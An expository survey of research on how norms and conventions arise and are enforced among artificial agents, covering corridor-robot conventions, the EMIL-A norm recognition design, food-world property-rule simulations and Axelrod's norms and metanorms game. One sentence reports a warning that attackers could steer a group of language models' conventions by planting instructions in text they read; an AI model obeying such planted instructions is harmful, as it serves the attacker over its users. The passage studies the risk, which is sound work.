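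These replies are persuasive about the group's behaviour, but the models may still have learned from their training data to repeat a successful choice, as Flint Ashery and colleagues accept. This matters little for explaining how conventions arise, because Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents were also given their learning rule, and the choice between left and right still emerged from their encounters. Training data may be a bigger problem in other games. In informal tests of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, most models' responses cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

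### When a group settles on a poor option

Letters, widgets and sides of a corridor are equally good, so it makes no difference which one wins. Often one option is better. Suppose that the corridor has a pillar near its right-hand wall. Robots that pass on the left now earn 3 each, those that pass on the right earn 1, and robots that block each other still lose 1. If a share p of the group keeps right, a robot can expect the following from a random meeting:

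- keeping right: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- keeping left: 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p

Keeping left and keeping right have the same expected payoff when p, the share of robots keeping right, is two-thirds. Above that share, keeping right has the higher payoff, even though every robot would gain three times as much if all kept left than if all kept right. Once the whole group keeps right, a robot that switches to the left alone loses 1 instead of gaining 1. Keeping left becomes the better choice only if more than a third of the group switches together.

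Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof does not rule this out, because it covers only games in which all conventions with a positive payoff have the same payoff. In those games, it guarantees each agent at least the payoff that agent could have secured by playing safe, and more whenever some convention has a higher payoff.

Walker and Wooldridge regard copying the majority as closer to imitation than to reasoned choice. They point out that imitation among people can produce riots, and they doubt that it will find the best option where one technical standard is better than another. Salazar, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Arcos (2010), in *Robust coordination in large convention spaces*, also consider it difficult to get agents to agree on a good convention without a central authority. They propose a mechanism that spreads conventions from agent to agent so that the group can find the best of many alternatives.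 *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* reports that conventions form in simulations of agents that learn to resolve conflicts, but that the conventions' stability and efficiency vary with the agents' payoffs.

Committed minorities could move a group out of a bad convention or into one. Flint Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers might influence the conventions of a group of models by planting instructions in the text the models read. Their experiment used harmless letters, and they leave testing conventions that touch on gender or race to future work.

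Haynes and colleagues write that when a convention has formed by itself, a designer can encourage or discourage it, but first has to detect it and judge whether it helps or harms the system. Detection is hard because the convention may exist only in what agents do. An agent that could recognise a norm and write it down for itself would make detection easier.

### Agents that look for a rule

In *Simulation and NorMAS*, Balke, Cranefield and colleagues distinguish two ways in which agents can pick up a norm that nobody has announced. They can imitate successful agents or use machine learning to find the action with the highest reward, or they can observe the society and infer its norms. Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, take the second approach with an agent design called EMIL-A. Its central part is a norm recognition module,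 which turns what the agent sees and hears into explicit beliefs about what is forbidden, obligatory or permitted.

For each input, the module records who acted or spoke, who observed this, what action the input concerned, and what type of input it was. An input may be an observed action, a statement of fact ("when asked, Paul answers"), a request ("could you answer?"), a message with "must", "must not" or "may", or a judgement such as "it is impolite not to answer".

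1. A message with "must" or a judgement of right and wrong creates a candidate belief, for example "one must answer when asked".
2. The agent now pays attention to anything that bears on this candidate, including ordinary actions, statements and requests.
3. If a large enough share of the others comply, the candidate becomes a normative belief. The agent stores it in long-term memory, where norms stand in order of salience, a measure of how active each norm is in the group.
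4. If no further evidence arrives within a fixed time, the agent drops the candidate.

In the corridor example, with an illustrative threshold of 70 per cent, a robot that hears "you must keep right" and then sees seven of ten others do so comes to believe that keeping right is obligatory. If it saw the same seven robots without hearing the message, it would recognise only a common habit. It would also not form the belief if it heard the message but saw everyone keep left. A copying robot would keep right in both of the first two cases.

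In the full design, further modules determine whether the agent adopts the norm as a goal and acts on it. Cecconi and colleagues leave these out of their simulations, where the recognition module alone guides the agent's decisions about norms.

The agents occupy a world of cells that each of them can colour red, black or grey. All the agents try to avoid clashing with the colours around them and to imitate their neighbours. Some, called norm detectives, can also follow the most salient norm they have recognised. Clashes have a numerical cost. Each black cell in view adds 2 to the cost of choosing red, each red cell adds 2 to the cost of choosing black, and any combination of grey with red or black costs 0.75.

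These goals can conflict, for example when an agent sees five red cells, three black and one grey. Red would cost 3 × 2 + 0.75 = 6.75, black would cost 5 × 2 + 0.75 = 10.75, and grey would cost 8 × 0.75 = 6. An agent that wants to avoid clashes chooses grey, and one that imitates the majority chooses red. A detective that has recognised a norm to use black may choose black, even though it has the highest cost at that moment. If everyone used the same colour, whichever it was, the cost would be zero. Imitation and the norm both lead the agent to accept a higher cost now, but both could benefit the group later by making the colours more uniform. Unlike imitation, a norm can favour a colour that is not the most common nearby, but it helps the group only if enough agents recognise it.

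### What an explicit norm makes possible

The difference is clearest when a newcomer arrives. In Walker and Wooldridge's world, a new agent starts with a random convention and has to watch the others until it has seen enough. Agents can shorten this process by sharing their successes, but they pass on experience rather than a rule. An agent with a recognition module can learn a rule from a sentence stating it, as long as what the agent sees afterwards agrees with that rule.

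An agent can also propose a norm that nobody follows yet. Balke and colleagues give the human example of Henry Dunant, the founder of the Red Cross, who promoted the norm that armies should treat wounded soldiers as neutral. They also describe simulations in which a "norm entrepreneur" recommends a norm to part of the population, for example half. In the naming game, a committed minority has no way to recommend its alternative and can only use it in repeated encounters. However, an EMIL-A agent that heard a proposal would need to see others comply before believing that the norm was in force, so the entrepreneur would still have to persuade some agents to comply first.

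Agents that move to a new setting keep their old habits whether or not those habits fit, like the robot that is blocked 101 times in a building where everyone keeps left. In EMIL-A, a normative belief specifies the situation and the agents to which it applies, so the robot can believe that one must keep right in the first building and look for a different rule in the second.

Agents can also question an explicit norm when it conflicts with another. *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation* (Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a theatre audience that should be quiet. If someone falls critically ill, a person who calls out for a doctor breaks that norm to follow a more important one. Agents can settle such conflicts with further rules, such as giving priority to the more recent norm or ranking some norms above others. An agent that has only a running total of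 past payoffs cannot represent the conflict, although it may happen to choose the right action.

Deliberate change becomes easier too. In the corridor with the pillar, the robots need to change sides together. Individual trials can't coordinate this, but an announcement that everyone must keep left from Monday could. The announcement may not work at once, though. Haynes and colleagues point out that during such a change, members may not know whether others expect them to follow the old norm or the new one. Robots that are unsure what the others expect may reasonably still keep right on Monday.

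Copying has the advantage of simplicity. A robot in the corridor needs only two running totals and a comparison. It doesn't have to understand words such as "must", share a language with the others, or have a name for what it is choosing, so the method suits widgets invented after the programmer wrote the code. Agents from different manufacturers could coordinate this way if they could all tell success from failure.

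Recognition can also go wrong in ways that copying can't. Balke and colleagues note that each agent infers norms from its own observations, so different agents may end up with different norms. Agents can also lie in their messages, a problem that Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues leave to future research. They also point out that most simulations give agents only a few possible actions. Even the data-mining methods developed to identify norms in richer settings had been tried with only four or eight actions, far fewer than agents would have in practice.

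Recognition also does not protect a group against bad norms. The threshold in EMIL-A measures how many others comply, not whether compliance benefits anyone. A robot that hears "you must keep right", and sees the others squeeze past the pillar, will conclude that keeping right is obligatory. It would then treat an inferior convention as a duty, and might tell newcomers to follow it. To notice that keeping left has a higher payoff, it would need to compare the two conventions as well as recognise the one in force.

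## A property rule among agents competing for food

When two agents want the same piece of food, a rule about who may eat it leaves one of them without a meal, whereas two robots in a corridor both gain by choosing the same side. Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi simulated the conflict over food in 1995 to study norms as a way to control aggression, because earlier work in artificial intelligence had mostly treated them as a way to coordinate. Walker and Wooldridge based their food-gathering world on this simulation. In *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) repeated the 1995 simulation and then mixed agents that follow the rule with agents that don't.

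### The world and its three kinds of agent

The world is a 10 by 10 grid, and an agent that walks off one side reappears on the opposite side. The grid holds 50 agents and 25 pieces of food. Every agent starts with a strength of 40, and each piece of food it eats adds 20. An agent sees the four cells next to its own and can smell food two steps away. Eating takes two time steps, after which a new piece of food appears in a random cell.

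Staller and Petta (2001), in *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms*, set out the order in which an agent considers its options:

1. If there is food in its cell, it eats.
2. If not, it moves towards free food that it can see or, failing that, smell.
3. If it finds no free food, it may attack a neighbour that is eating.
4. If it doesn't attack, it moves at random, or stays put when all the neighbouring cells are occupied.

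A move uses 1 unit of strength, and a piece of food provides 20. In an attack, the attacker and the victim lose 4 units each, and the stronger agent gets the food. Suppose an agent with a strength of 500 attacks one with a strength of 300 that has just begun to eat. If the attacker finishes the meal undisturbed, it gains a net 16 units, while the victim loses 4 units and the meal. But a third agent may attack before the meal is over. After three attacks over the same piece, the agents have lost 24 units between them, more than the food provides. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, points out that several agents can keep snatching food from each other without ever eating it, although all of them would do better by sharing.

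The three kinds of agent differ only in whom they attack:

- A blind agent attacks any neighbour that is eating, however strong.
- A strategic agent attacks only if the eater is no stronger than itself.
- A normative agent does not attack a neighbour that is eating its own food.

Under what later researchers call the finder-keeper norm, food belongs to the agent that finds it. At the start of a run, each agent owns the food in the four cells around it, and in Hales's version each new piece belongs to the nearest agent. The norm limits fighting but doesn't end it, because an agent following the norm may still attack a neighbour that is eating food the neighbour doesn't own.

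### When all the agents are alike

Castelfranchi and colleagues ran each kind of agent by itself 100 times, for 2,000 time steps each. The averages were as follows.

| | Average strength | Spread of strength | Attacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Normative | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

Their table labels the spread "Var", but Hales explains that it is a standard deviation. The normative agents were the strongest on average and the least aggressive, and strength was distributed most equally among them.

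Much of the normative agents' lead over blind agents comes directly from fighting less. Each attack destroys 8 units of strength, and over a run each blind agent lost about 1,480 units to fighting, while each normative agent lost about 480. That difference of 1,000 accounts for most of the normative agents' lead of 1,298. By the same calculation, fighting less explains only about 260 of their lead of 858 over strategic agents. The rest probably comes from delayed meals, since strategic agents pick fights they can win and each successful attack means an agent has to start eating again.

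Three other teams rebuilt all or part of the simulation, and all of them found normative agents the strongest, the most equal and the least aggressive. Normative agents ended 18 per cent stronger than strategic ones in the original simulation by Castelfranchi and colleagues, 28 per cent stronger in Staller and Petta's version, 24 per cent in Saam and Harrer's *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* (1999), and only 8 per cent in Hales's version. Some of this variation comes from the order in which agents act. In the original, all agents act at once and several can attack one victim together, whereas Saam and Harrer's agents take turns and Hales's act in random order. Hales's normative agents also never attack a stronger neighbour, which helps to explain why they made only 940 attacks.

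The bounded-loss test, one of the three tests of acceptable cost, compares an agent with one that has the world to itself. A lone agent would need only one or two moves between meals and, on a rough estimate, would collect about 11,000 in 2,000 steps. Normative agents averaged about half of that, but most of the loss comes from sharing 25 pieces of food among 50 agents, and the loss was larger without the rule. The simulation does not provide a guaranteed minimum like the one Shoham and Tennenholtz proved for their robots. Still, a normative agent two standard deviations below the average had 4,377, slightly more than the average blind agent.

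All agents start with a strength of 40, and each can expect to end up stronger with the property rule than without it. But the agents who end up strongest in a strategic society would have reason to object to the rule. If strengths follow a bell curve, about three in ten strategic agents finish above 5,585, the average under the rule, and most of these would probably have finished weaker if everyone had respected property.

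The test of whether obedience pays needs a population in which some agents disobey.

### When half the population cheats

In the next experiments, half the agents follow the rule and half do not. The table gives their average strengths. The first two rows come from Hales, who reprints the earlier results for mixed populations. In the other two rows, the normative agents keep track of who has cheated.

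| Mixed population | Cheaters | Normative agents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and normative | 5,221 | 4,124 | 4,673 |
| Strategic and normative | 5,897 | 2,634 | 4,266 |
| The same, each agent remembers who cheated it | 5,973 | 3,764 | 4,869 |
| The same, agents also share what they know | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,851 |

Normative agents did badly among cheaters, especially strategic ones. Blind agents waste strength on attacks they can't win, whereas strategic agents attack only when they are at least as strong as their victims. As the normative agents fall behind in strength, strategic agents can safely attack more of them. The cheaters' own food is also safer than it would be among other cheaters, because half their neighbours respect it. According to Castelfranchi and colleagues, the norm burdens only the normative agents, while the others benefit from their presence.

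Among strategic cheaters, the rule fails all three tests. Normative agents end with less than half of what they have when everyone obeys, and less than a quarter of what a lone agent might collect. They are also 2,093 worse off than the average agent in a society where everyone is strategic and nobody respects property. Finally, they do worse than the cheaters, who end with 5,897, more even than the 5,585 agents have when all obey. The experiment does not show how much a single cheater would gain, but a lone cheater would probably do better still, because the other 49 agents would respect its food and it would have no other cheaters to compete with.

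The collective gain seen when everyone obeys the rule also disappears when only half the agents adopt it. Average strength falls from 4,727 when all agents are strategic to 4,266, and the number of attacks rises from 4,634 to about 5,200.

Normative agents lose much less when they share a society with blind agents. They end with a strength of 4,124, only 163 less than agents in an entirely blind society. The average over both groups is 386 higher than in that society, but only the blind agents gain, ending 934 stronger. Cheating therefore still brings more strength than obeying.

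### Remembering cheaters and warning others

Castelfranchi and colleagues then gave the normative agents a memory. As Hales describes it, each normative agent starts with a good mark for every other agent. If another agent attacks it while it is eating its own food, it marks the attacker as a cheater. From then on it treats the cheater as a strategic agent would, taking the cheater's food whenever it is strong enough. It continues to respect the property of agents it has not marked as cheaters.

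Memory alone raised the normative agents' strength from 2,634 to 3,764 but did not reduce the cheaters' strength. With 25 agents on each side, each normative agent has to identify all 25 cheaters for itself, so it may take 625 robberies before every normative agent knows every cheater.

In the last experiment, normative agents exchanged their lists whenever they met, ignoring any neighbour they had marked as a cheater. One robbery per cheater could then be enough to warn the whole group. The gap between cheaters and normative agents shrank to 234, from 3,263 without memory and 2,209 with memory alone. Castelfranchi and colleagues report that without this exchange the normative agents never came close to matching the cheaters, even on crowded grids, where the norm otherwise worked best.

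With gossip, normative agents end with 4,734 on average, almost the same as the 4,727 for agents in a wholly strategic society, which has no rule. Cheaters end with 4,968, which is 241 more than in the strategic society and slightly more than the normative agents in their own population. But 4,968 is now below the 5,585 that everyone earns when all obey, so half the population could no longer gain by turning to theft together. A lone cheater might do even worse, because the other 49 agents would soon know about it, although the experiment does not test this.

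The improvement came partly from normative agents obeying the rule less often. They made 1,284 attacks when they relied on their own memories and 2,031 when they shared them. The total number of attacks, 4,448, was only slightly lower than in a society without the rule. Sharing memories protected the normative agents, but it did not make the society as peaceful as one made up only of such agents.

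Hales's repetition gives a less favourable result. With memory alone, the normative agents ended with 2,870 against the cheaters' 5,329. Gossip again closed most of the gap, bringing the figures to 3,880 and 4,317. But a wholly strategic society averages 4,134 in Hales's version, so even with gossip the normative agents lost 254 by following the rule. Hales suggests that the random order of play weakens reputation, but says that the exact mechanism remains uninvestigated. Whether gossip makes compliance acceptable, by the test that nobody should lose by it, therefore depends on a detail of the simulation unrelated to property.

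The method also relies on the generous assumptions that agents never lie about each other, that a bad mark is permanent, and that passing on a report costs nothing. Santos and colleagues, in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, observe that most studies assume free reporting, and find that only two norms can sustain cooperation in their model when reports have a cost. Younger (2004) simulated food sharing in *The Effect of Communicating Normative Reputation on the Benefits of Resource Sharing* and found that gossip mattered most where there was no social structure, and less in clusters where agents often met and could judge each other directly.

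### Judging whole groups

Even with gossip, each cheater robs at least one normative agent before its bad reputation can spread. Hales tried to reduce these losses by attaching reputations to groups. Every agent belongs to a visible group, and a single theft gives the whole group a bad name. With gossip and ten groups of five, each made up entirely of cheaters or entirely of normative agents, the normative agents finished ahead for the first time, with 4,370 against 3,906. With just two groups, one containing all the cheaters and the other all the normative agents, their lead grew to 4,559 against 3,730. The cheaters did worse than agents in a society without the rule.

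Hales then moved one agent from each group into the other. The normative agents lost their lead, ending with 3,993 against 4,146. A cheater in the normative group gives the whole group a bad reputation, so its honest members lose their protection. When normative agents rob each other because of this reputation, the victims record further bad marks, and soon almost everyone behaves strategically. When agents judge each other by group, the norm benefits its followers only if the groups match behaviour exactly, which a designer could rarely guarantee in an open system.

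It is also uncertain whether norm-followers could become common without a designer. In *Reproduction of normative agents*, Paolucci and Conte (1999) let agents reproduce in a version of this world with reputations, and concluded that acting for the good of the group may give an adaptive advantage. But when Saam and Harrer let agents learn from each other, one group almost always died out, because food appeared in random places and a minority couldn't stay together for protection. Hales found that normative agents did better when they outnumbered the cheaters and worse when they were the minority, and inferred that a small number of them would need to live close together to spread.

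### Does the rule make agents more equal?

In the first experiments, normative agents differed less from one another in strength than the other agents did, and Conte and Castelfranchi suggested that norms which control aggression have an equalising role. Saam and Harrer doubt that this holds generally, drawing on Karl Marx's argument that norms serve the interests of the ruling class. In the original world, all agents start with the same strength and every piece of food is worth the same, so there is little inequality for a property rule to preserve.

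They made the world less equal in two ways. In the first, agents have a chance to reproduce once every 100 steps. Two neighbours pool their strength, die and leave it to two children, either in equal halves or with 90 per cent going to one child. In the second, food that appears in a cell occupied by a strong agent is worth more:

v = 20 + β(s − 40)

Here s is the agent's strength, β sets the size of the bonus, and v is never less than 20. With β at 0.2, a piece of food that lands on an agent with a strength of 5,040 is worth 1,020. The agent can eat only 20 units every two steps, so the food lasts a long time. Saam and Harrer removed this limit on eating in their final version.

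The table gives the standard deviation of strength in each world, followed in brackets by the same figure divided by the average strength.

| World | Blind | Strategic | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,690 (0.35) | 1,967 (0.33) | 404 (0.05) |
| Equal inheritance | 202 (0.04) | 244 (0.04) | 77 (0.01) |
| 90 per cent to one child | 7,662 (1.58) | 9,304 (1.56) | 11,392 (1.54) |
| Bonus, β = 0.2 | 4,832 (0.90) | 6,070 (0.78) | 2,275 (0.27) |
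| Bonus, β = 10 | 7,651 (1.15) | 8,453 (0.96) | 7,879 (0.87) |
| Bonus, β = 0.0375, no eating limit | 192,707 (0.78) | 224,561 (0.80) | 331,122 (0.39) |

Saam and Harrer measure inequality by the standard deviation alone. The normative agents were the most equal in the first two worlds and in the one with a small bonus. Blind aggression produced the smallest differences in the other three, and the normative agents had the largest differences in two of those. Saam and Harrer conclude that the finder-keeper norm reduces inequality in fairly equal societies and increases it in most of the unequal ones. They advise caution about the final version, where the numbers became extremely large.

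The figures in brackets weaken this conclusion. Normative agents were the strongest on average in all these worlds, and absolute differences grow with average strength even if each agent's share of the total stays the same. Relative to the average, normative agents were never the most unequal. The rule barely changed relative inequality when one child inherited 90 per cent, and reduced it in the worlds with a bonus.

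The finding that the equalising effect depends on the surrounding rules does hold up. Unequal inheritance cancels the effect completely, and the absolute gap between strong and weak agents then becomes larger with the property rule than without it. Normative agents in that world average 7,404 against 5,958 for strategic ones, but the spread among normative agents is larger than their average, so many of them must have very little. A designer therefore can't tell from the average alone whether anyone loses.

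### A rule that binds only its followers

Saam and Harrer also question whether the simulation contains a norm at all. Conte and Castelfranchi had distinguished norms built into agents as constraints, as goals and as obligations, and had argued for agents that represent norms in their minds. But the normative agents in the simulation have the rule in their code and can't consider breaking it. In the terms used for the warehouse robots, the norm is implicit and hard-wired. Although the marks on the food are data, the agents have no statement of the rule to read or question.

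Saam and Harrer's other objection is that the cheaters can't violate the finder-keeper rule, because it doesn't apply to them. Conte and Castelfranchi follow H. L. A. Hart in regarding a norm as an obligation that a society imposes on its members, yet nobody in the simulation imposes the rule on the cheaters, whose program contains a different one. Saam and Harrer argue that the other agents therefore can't punish the cheaters for violating it. If anything, the normative agents break the norm when they rob a cheater that is eating its own food.

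The objection is right about the wording, and it changes what the experiments are evidence for. They measure what happens when two kinds of program meet, not whether agents would choose to obey. With reputations, the rule is really "respect the property of those who respect yours". But a cheater faces the same consequences whatever terms are used, so the results still show how much protection such a rule gives its followers.

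Saam and Harrer built a version in which the norm applies to everyone. Following the sociologist Hans Haferkamp, they divided the agents into a powerful in-group that obeys and a weaker out-group that does not. Members of the in-group pay a tax that is divided among all the agents. They also fine any thief they see, at some cost to themselves. Each fine adds to their power, which makes the food that appears near them more valuable.

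Against blind agents, the in-group finished slightly ahead, 3,717 to 3,437. Against strategic agents, it did even worse than in the original mixed population, finishing with 2,086 to their 6,195. The taxes and fines weakened the in-group, and its larger pieces of food gave the thieves more to steal. The agents being robbed also bore the burden of punishing the thieves. Saam and Harrer consider the model incomplete because agents can gain power but never use it up. Still, their results show that imposing a norm on everyone does not by itself keep the agents who obey it from losing out.

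### Hungry agents that break the rule

In all these versions, an agent either always respects its neighbours' property or follows a program without that rule. Staller and Petta wanted agents that could obey a norm on one occasion and break it on another, as people do. They drew on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise when people evaluate what a situation means for their concerns. Their agents have two concerns, hunger and respect for the finder-keeper norm.

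An agent's hunger is 8,000 minus its strength, and its urge to attack a neighbour that is eating has the same value. If the neighbour owns the food, the agent subtracts a fixed number N, which represents how much it cares about the norm, and gives up the attack if the result is negative. For example, an agent with a strength of 2,500 has a hunger of 5,500. If N is 6,000, the result is −500 and the agent leaves its neighbour alone. If N is 5,000, the result is 500 and it attacks unless it has a stronger urge to do something else. An agent therefore starts to respect property once its strength exceeds 8,000 − N.

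Staller and Petta gave all 50 agents the same N and raised it in steps of 1,000. With N at zero the agents behaved like blind ones, and at 8,000 they always obeyed the norm. In between, agents with more concern for the norm generally fought less and were stronger, but equality did not improve at the same rate.

| N | Attacks per run | Average strength | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,308 | 4,020 | 1,722 |
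| 5,000 | 6,902 | 4,624 | 1,531 |
| 7,000 | 3,289 | 5,408 | 1,413 |
| 8,000 | 1,482 | 5,955 | 418 |

With an N of 7,000, the agents achieved about three-quarters of the possible reduction in attacks and nearly three-quarters of the gain in strength, but only a quarter of the reduction in inequality. This last share is small because these agents ignore the norm early in the run, until they reach a strength of 1,000, and by then some are well ahead of others. The norm protects strong and weak owners alike, so it then does little to reduce the differences that earlier fighting created.

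The experiment shows that a property rule can produce most of its collective gain even if hungry agents break it. Agents that were already weak when the others began to obey benefit least. The model reduces emotion to a single subtraction. Because all the agents care equally about the norm, the experiment does not show how they would fare among cheaters.

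## Punishing violators, and punishing those who do not punish

In Saam and Harrer's version of the food world, the agents that obeyed the property rule took a loss on every fine they imposed and ended up far worse off than the strategic thieves. Any one of them could have avoided this loss by obeying the rule and leaving the fining to others. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had studied this problem earlier in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), which simulates agents that choose both whether to break a norm and whether to punish others for breaking it. Axelrod defines a norm by behaviour and treats it as a matter of degree, so a norm is stronger the more regularly people follow a pattern and the more often others punish those they catch departing from it. The norm in the simulation is implicit because no agent holds a statement of it.

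### The norms game

Twenty agents play the game. Each has a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness, both ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of one-seventh. In every round, each agent gets one opportunity to defect.

1. The program draws a random number S between 0 and 1. This is the chance that any particular one of the other agents will see a defection, and the agent knows it.
2. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than S. It then gains 3, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1.
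3. Each agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. A punishment costs the defector 9 and the punisher 2.

After four rounds the program adds up each agent's payoffs and creates a new generation. Agents at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one, so successful strategies spread. The program stores each strategy as six binary digits, and each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping when copied, which keeps introducing new strategies.

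One defection lowers the group's total payoff by 16, because the defector gains 3 and the others lose 19 between them. If all the agents defect, each gains 3 and loses 19, ending the round with −16 instead of 0. All of them are therefore better off if everyone keeps the norm, and as long as they do, no agent has to give up any payoff to punish another.

Each punishment reduces the group's total payoff by 11. If S is 0.5 and every witness punishes, a defection leads to 9.5 punishments on average. Together they reduce the total by 104.5, more than six times the damage done by the defection itself.

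With an average vengefulness of V among the other agents, a defector can expect to lose 19 × S × V × 9 = 171SV. Defection stops paying when

171SV > 3.

If every witness punishes (V = 1), defection stops benefiting the defector once S exceeds 1.8 per cent. If witnesses punish one time in seven, S has to exceed 12 per cent. When V is below 1.8 per cent, defection benefits the defector even if everyone is certain to see it.

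### Leaving the punishment to others

Deterrence benefits the whole group, but each punisher alone bears the loss from punishing. A defector's strategy is fixed for the generation, so it won't treat the punisher any better afterwards. If boldness dies out later, agents that never punished anyone benefit just as much. For example, if all the agents have a boldness of 3/7, an agent that always punishes will see about seven defections in a generation and lose 14 points by punishing them. An agent with no vengefulness avoids this loss and leaves more copies. As vengefulness declines, bolder agents start to score higher, and the norm collapses.

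This is a free-rider problem in enforcement, on top of the one the norm was meant to solve. It also affects people. The experimental study *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* notes that punishers could recover the cost if their targets then treated them better, but that this seldom seems to happen in experiments. Punishers might also gain a useful reputation, which differs from the warnings about cheaters in the food world.

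Axelrod ran the norms game five times, for 100 generations each. The runs had three completely different outcomes, but he concluded that the game should spend most of its time with high boldness and little vengefulness. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilt the program and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had expected. The paper also shows mathematically that total collapse is the game's only evolutionarily stable state, meaning that any single agent that changes its strategy does worse than the rest.

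The problem is smaller when each punisher gives up little and many agents share the work. In *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008) test this with 100 agents in a park, half of which litter at the start. Some of the others punish litterers they meet. How many punishments it takes to make a litterer stop depends on how stubborn it is, and an agent whose score falls from 100 to below 50 changes its behaviour.

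When each punishment reduced the punisher's score by 0.01, the norm against littering spread through the whole park with 25 or 50 per cent punishers. With only 10 per cent, littering declined at first, but then the punishers' scores fell to the limit, they became litterers themselves, and eventually everyone littered. With 25 per cent punishers, the norm still succeeded when each punishment took 0.1 off the punisher's score. At 0.5 the outcome varied from run to run, and at 1 or 10 everyone littered. When a public "newspaper" reported that the park was dirty, other non-litterers joined in the punishing, and the norm succeeded even with 10 per cent regular punishers and a loss of 0.1 per punishment.

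However, the payoffs in this model suggest that a norm can spread through punishment without bringing any collective gain. An agent gains 0.5 by littering and loses 0.5 by not littering, a difference of 1. Each piece of litter takes 0.01 from each of the 100 agents, which also adds up to 1. If the agents bear this loss once per act, their total payoff is no higher in a clean park than in a dirty one, and punishment only reduces it.

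### The metanorm

Axelrod's solution was a metanorm under which agents also punish those who see a defection and do nothing. Each of the 18 agents other than the defector and the silent witness notices the silence with the same probability S as it would a defection and, if it does, punishes the witness with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The payoffs are also the same as when a defection is punished, −9 for the silent witness and −2 for the agent that punishes it.

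A witness that stays silent saves 2, but can expect to lose 18 × S × V × 9 = 162SV. Punishing is therefore cheaper than silence when

162SV > 2.

If S is 0.5, this holds once average vengefulness exceeds about 2.5 per cent. No further rule is needed for punishing those who ignore silent witnesses, because a single trait controls both kinds of punishment. An agent cannot punish defectors to protect itself while sparing witnesses who stay silent.

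Axelrod again ran the game five times for 100 generations, and the norm became established in all five runs. He concluded that the metanorm can prevent defections if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

### What longer runs showed

Galan and Izquierdo obtained the same result over the same period, with the norm in place in almost all of their 1,000 runs after 100 generations. But it collapsed in most runs as they continued towards a million generations. They also proved that the starting conditions make no difference in the long run, because mutation can turn any strategy into any other, so the population can reach any state from any other.

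They then changed one feature of the metanorms game at a time and ran each version 1,000 times for 200,000 generations.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent | the norm collapses much sooner, and rarely recovers |
| Punishment for silence cut to a tenth (0.9 for the witness, 0.2 for the punisher) | the norm collapses quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | the norm is established in almost all runs |
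| Copying by random tournament, in which the better of two agents leaves a copy | the norm collapses quickly, and almost always in the long run |

The norm is vulnerable because it deters almost all defections that others are likely to see. When agents copy each other, an agent's success depends on how its score compares with the others' scores. A defector gains 3 while any other agent loses 1, a lead of 4, and the other agent may lose another 2 by punishing. With full vengefulness, defection therefore gives an agent an advantage only when S is below 4/169, or 2.4 per cent. Other agents will hardly ever see such a defection, and they will hardly ever notice if a witness ignores it. By the formula above, a witness loses less by staying silent than by punishing when S is below 2/162, or 1.2 per cent. If boldness falls slightly further, witnesses can safely ignore most of the remaining defections,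 so vengefulness is no longer an advantage.

In the program, boldness changes in steps of one-seventh, so agents that keep the norm usually have a boldness of zero and nobody defects. Vengefulness then has no effect on payoffs and drifts at random. By the time a mutation makes an agent bold again, there may be too few vengeful agents left to punish it. A low mutation rate gives vengefulness more time to drift before another bold agent appears, and noisier copying lets it drift further in each generation.

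The same arithmetic explains the other two changes. With the weaker punishment for silence, a witness can expect to lose only 16.2SV, so even at full vengefulness a witness does better to stay silent whenever S is below 12 per cent, which includes every defection an agent would risk. With a temptation of 10, agents gain by defecting at any S up to 11/169, or 6.5 per cent. Violations are then common and visible enough for other agents to catch silent witnesses, and vengefulness stays high. Reducing the penalty for defection has a similar effect. Contrary to what a designer would expect, a norm can therefore last longer when agents have more reason to break it.

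Galan and Izquierdo consider the weaker punishment for silence more realistic than Axelrod's. In his version, a defector can lose at most 171 for one defection, while the punishments for silence in a round can add up to 3,078 for a single agent. They cite Yamagishi and Takahashi, who point out that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain about it. Galan and Izquierdo also doubt that the norm could survive if agents could be vengeful towards defectors without being vengeful towards silent witnesses. Agents that obeyed the norm but left its enforcement to others would then have an advantage again.

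Axelrod's description of the copying rule is ambiguous when all agents have the same payoff, which happens often when nobody defects. Galan and Izquierdo report that handling this case differently can significantly change the long-term results.

The metanorm still has some value despite the replication. A norm that usually lasts 100 generations may last long enough for a system that its owner restarts or updates regularly, although the model does not specify how long a generation is in practice. A designer who builds all the agents could also prevent the drift by holding their vengefulness constant. In an open system with many designers, each would have a reason to leave vengefulness out.

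### Norms that agents keep without punishment

A designer can avoid having to enforce norms by choosing ones that agents have no reason to abandon. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea of evolutionary stability from one norm to a set with one norm for each situation that agents may meet. The set is stable if, once everyone has adopted it, no agent would do better with a different norm in any of those situations.

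Their program searches for such sets while the agents run, without knowing the situations or payoffs in advance. They test it on simulated cars at a crossroads on a 7-by-7 grid. When cars collide, the program records the situation just before the collision and writes several norms for it, such as "give way to the right" and "never give way". It distributes these equally among the cars and records how well each norm does. A car earns 0 if it collides, 0.7 if it avoids a collision but can't move forward, and 1 if it moves forward safely. Norms that earn more than average then spread to more cars.

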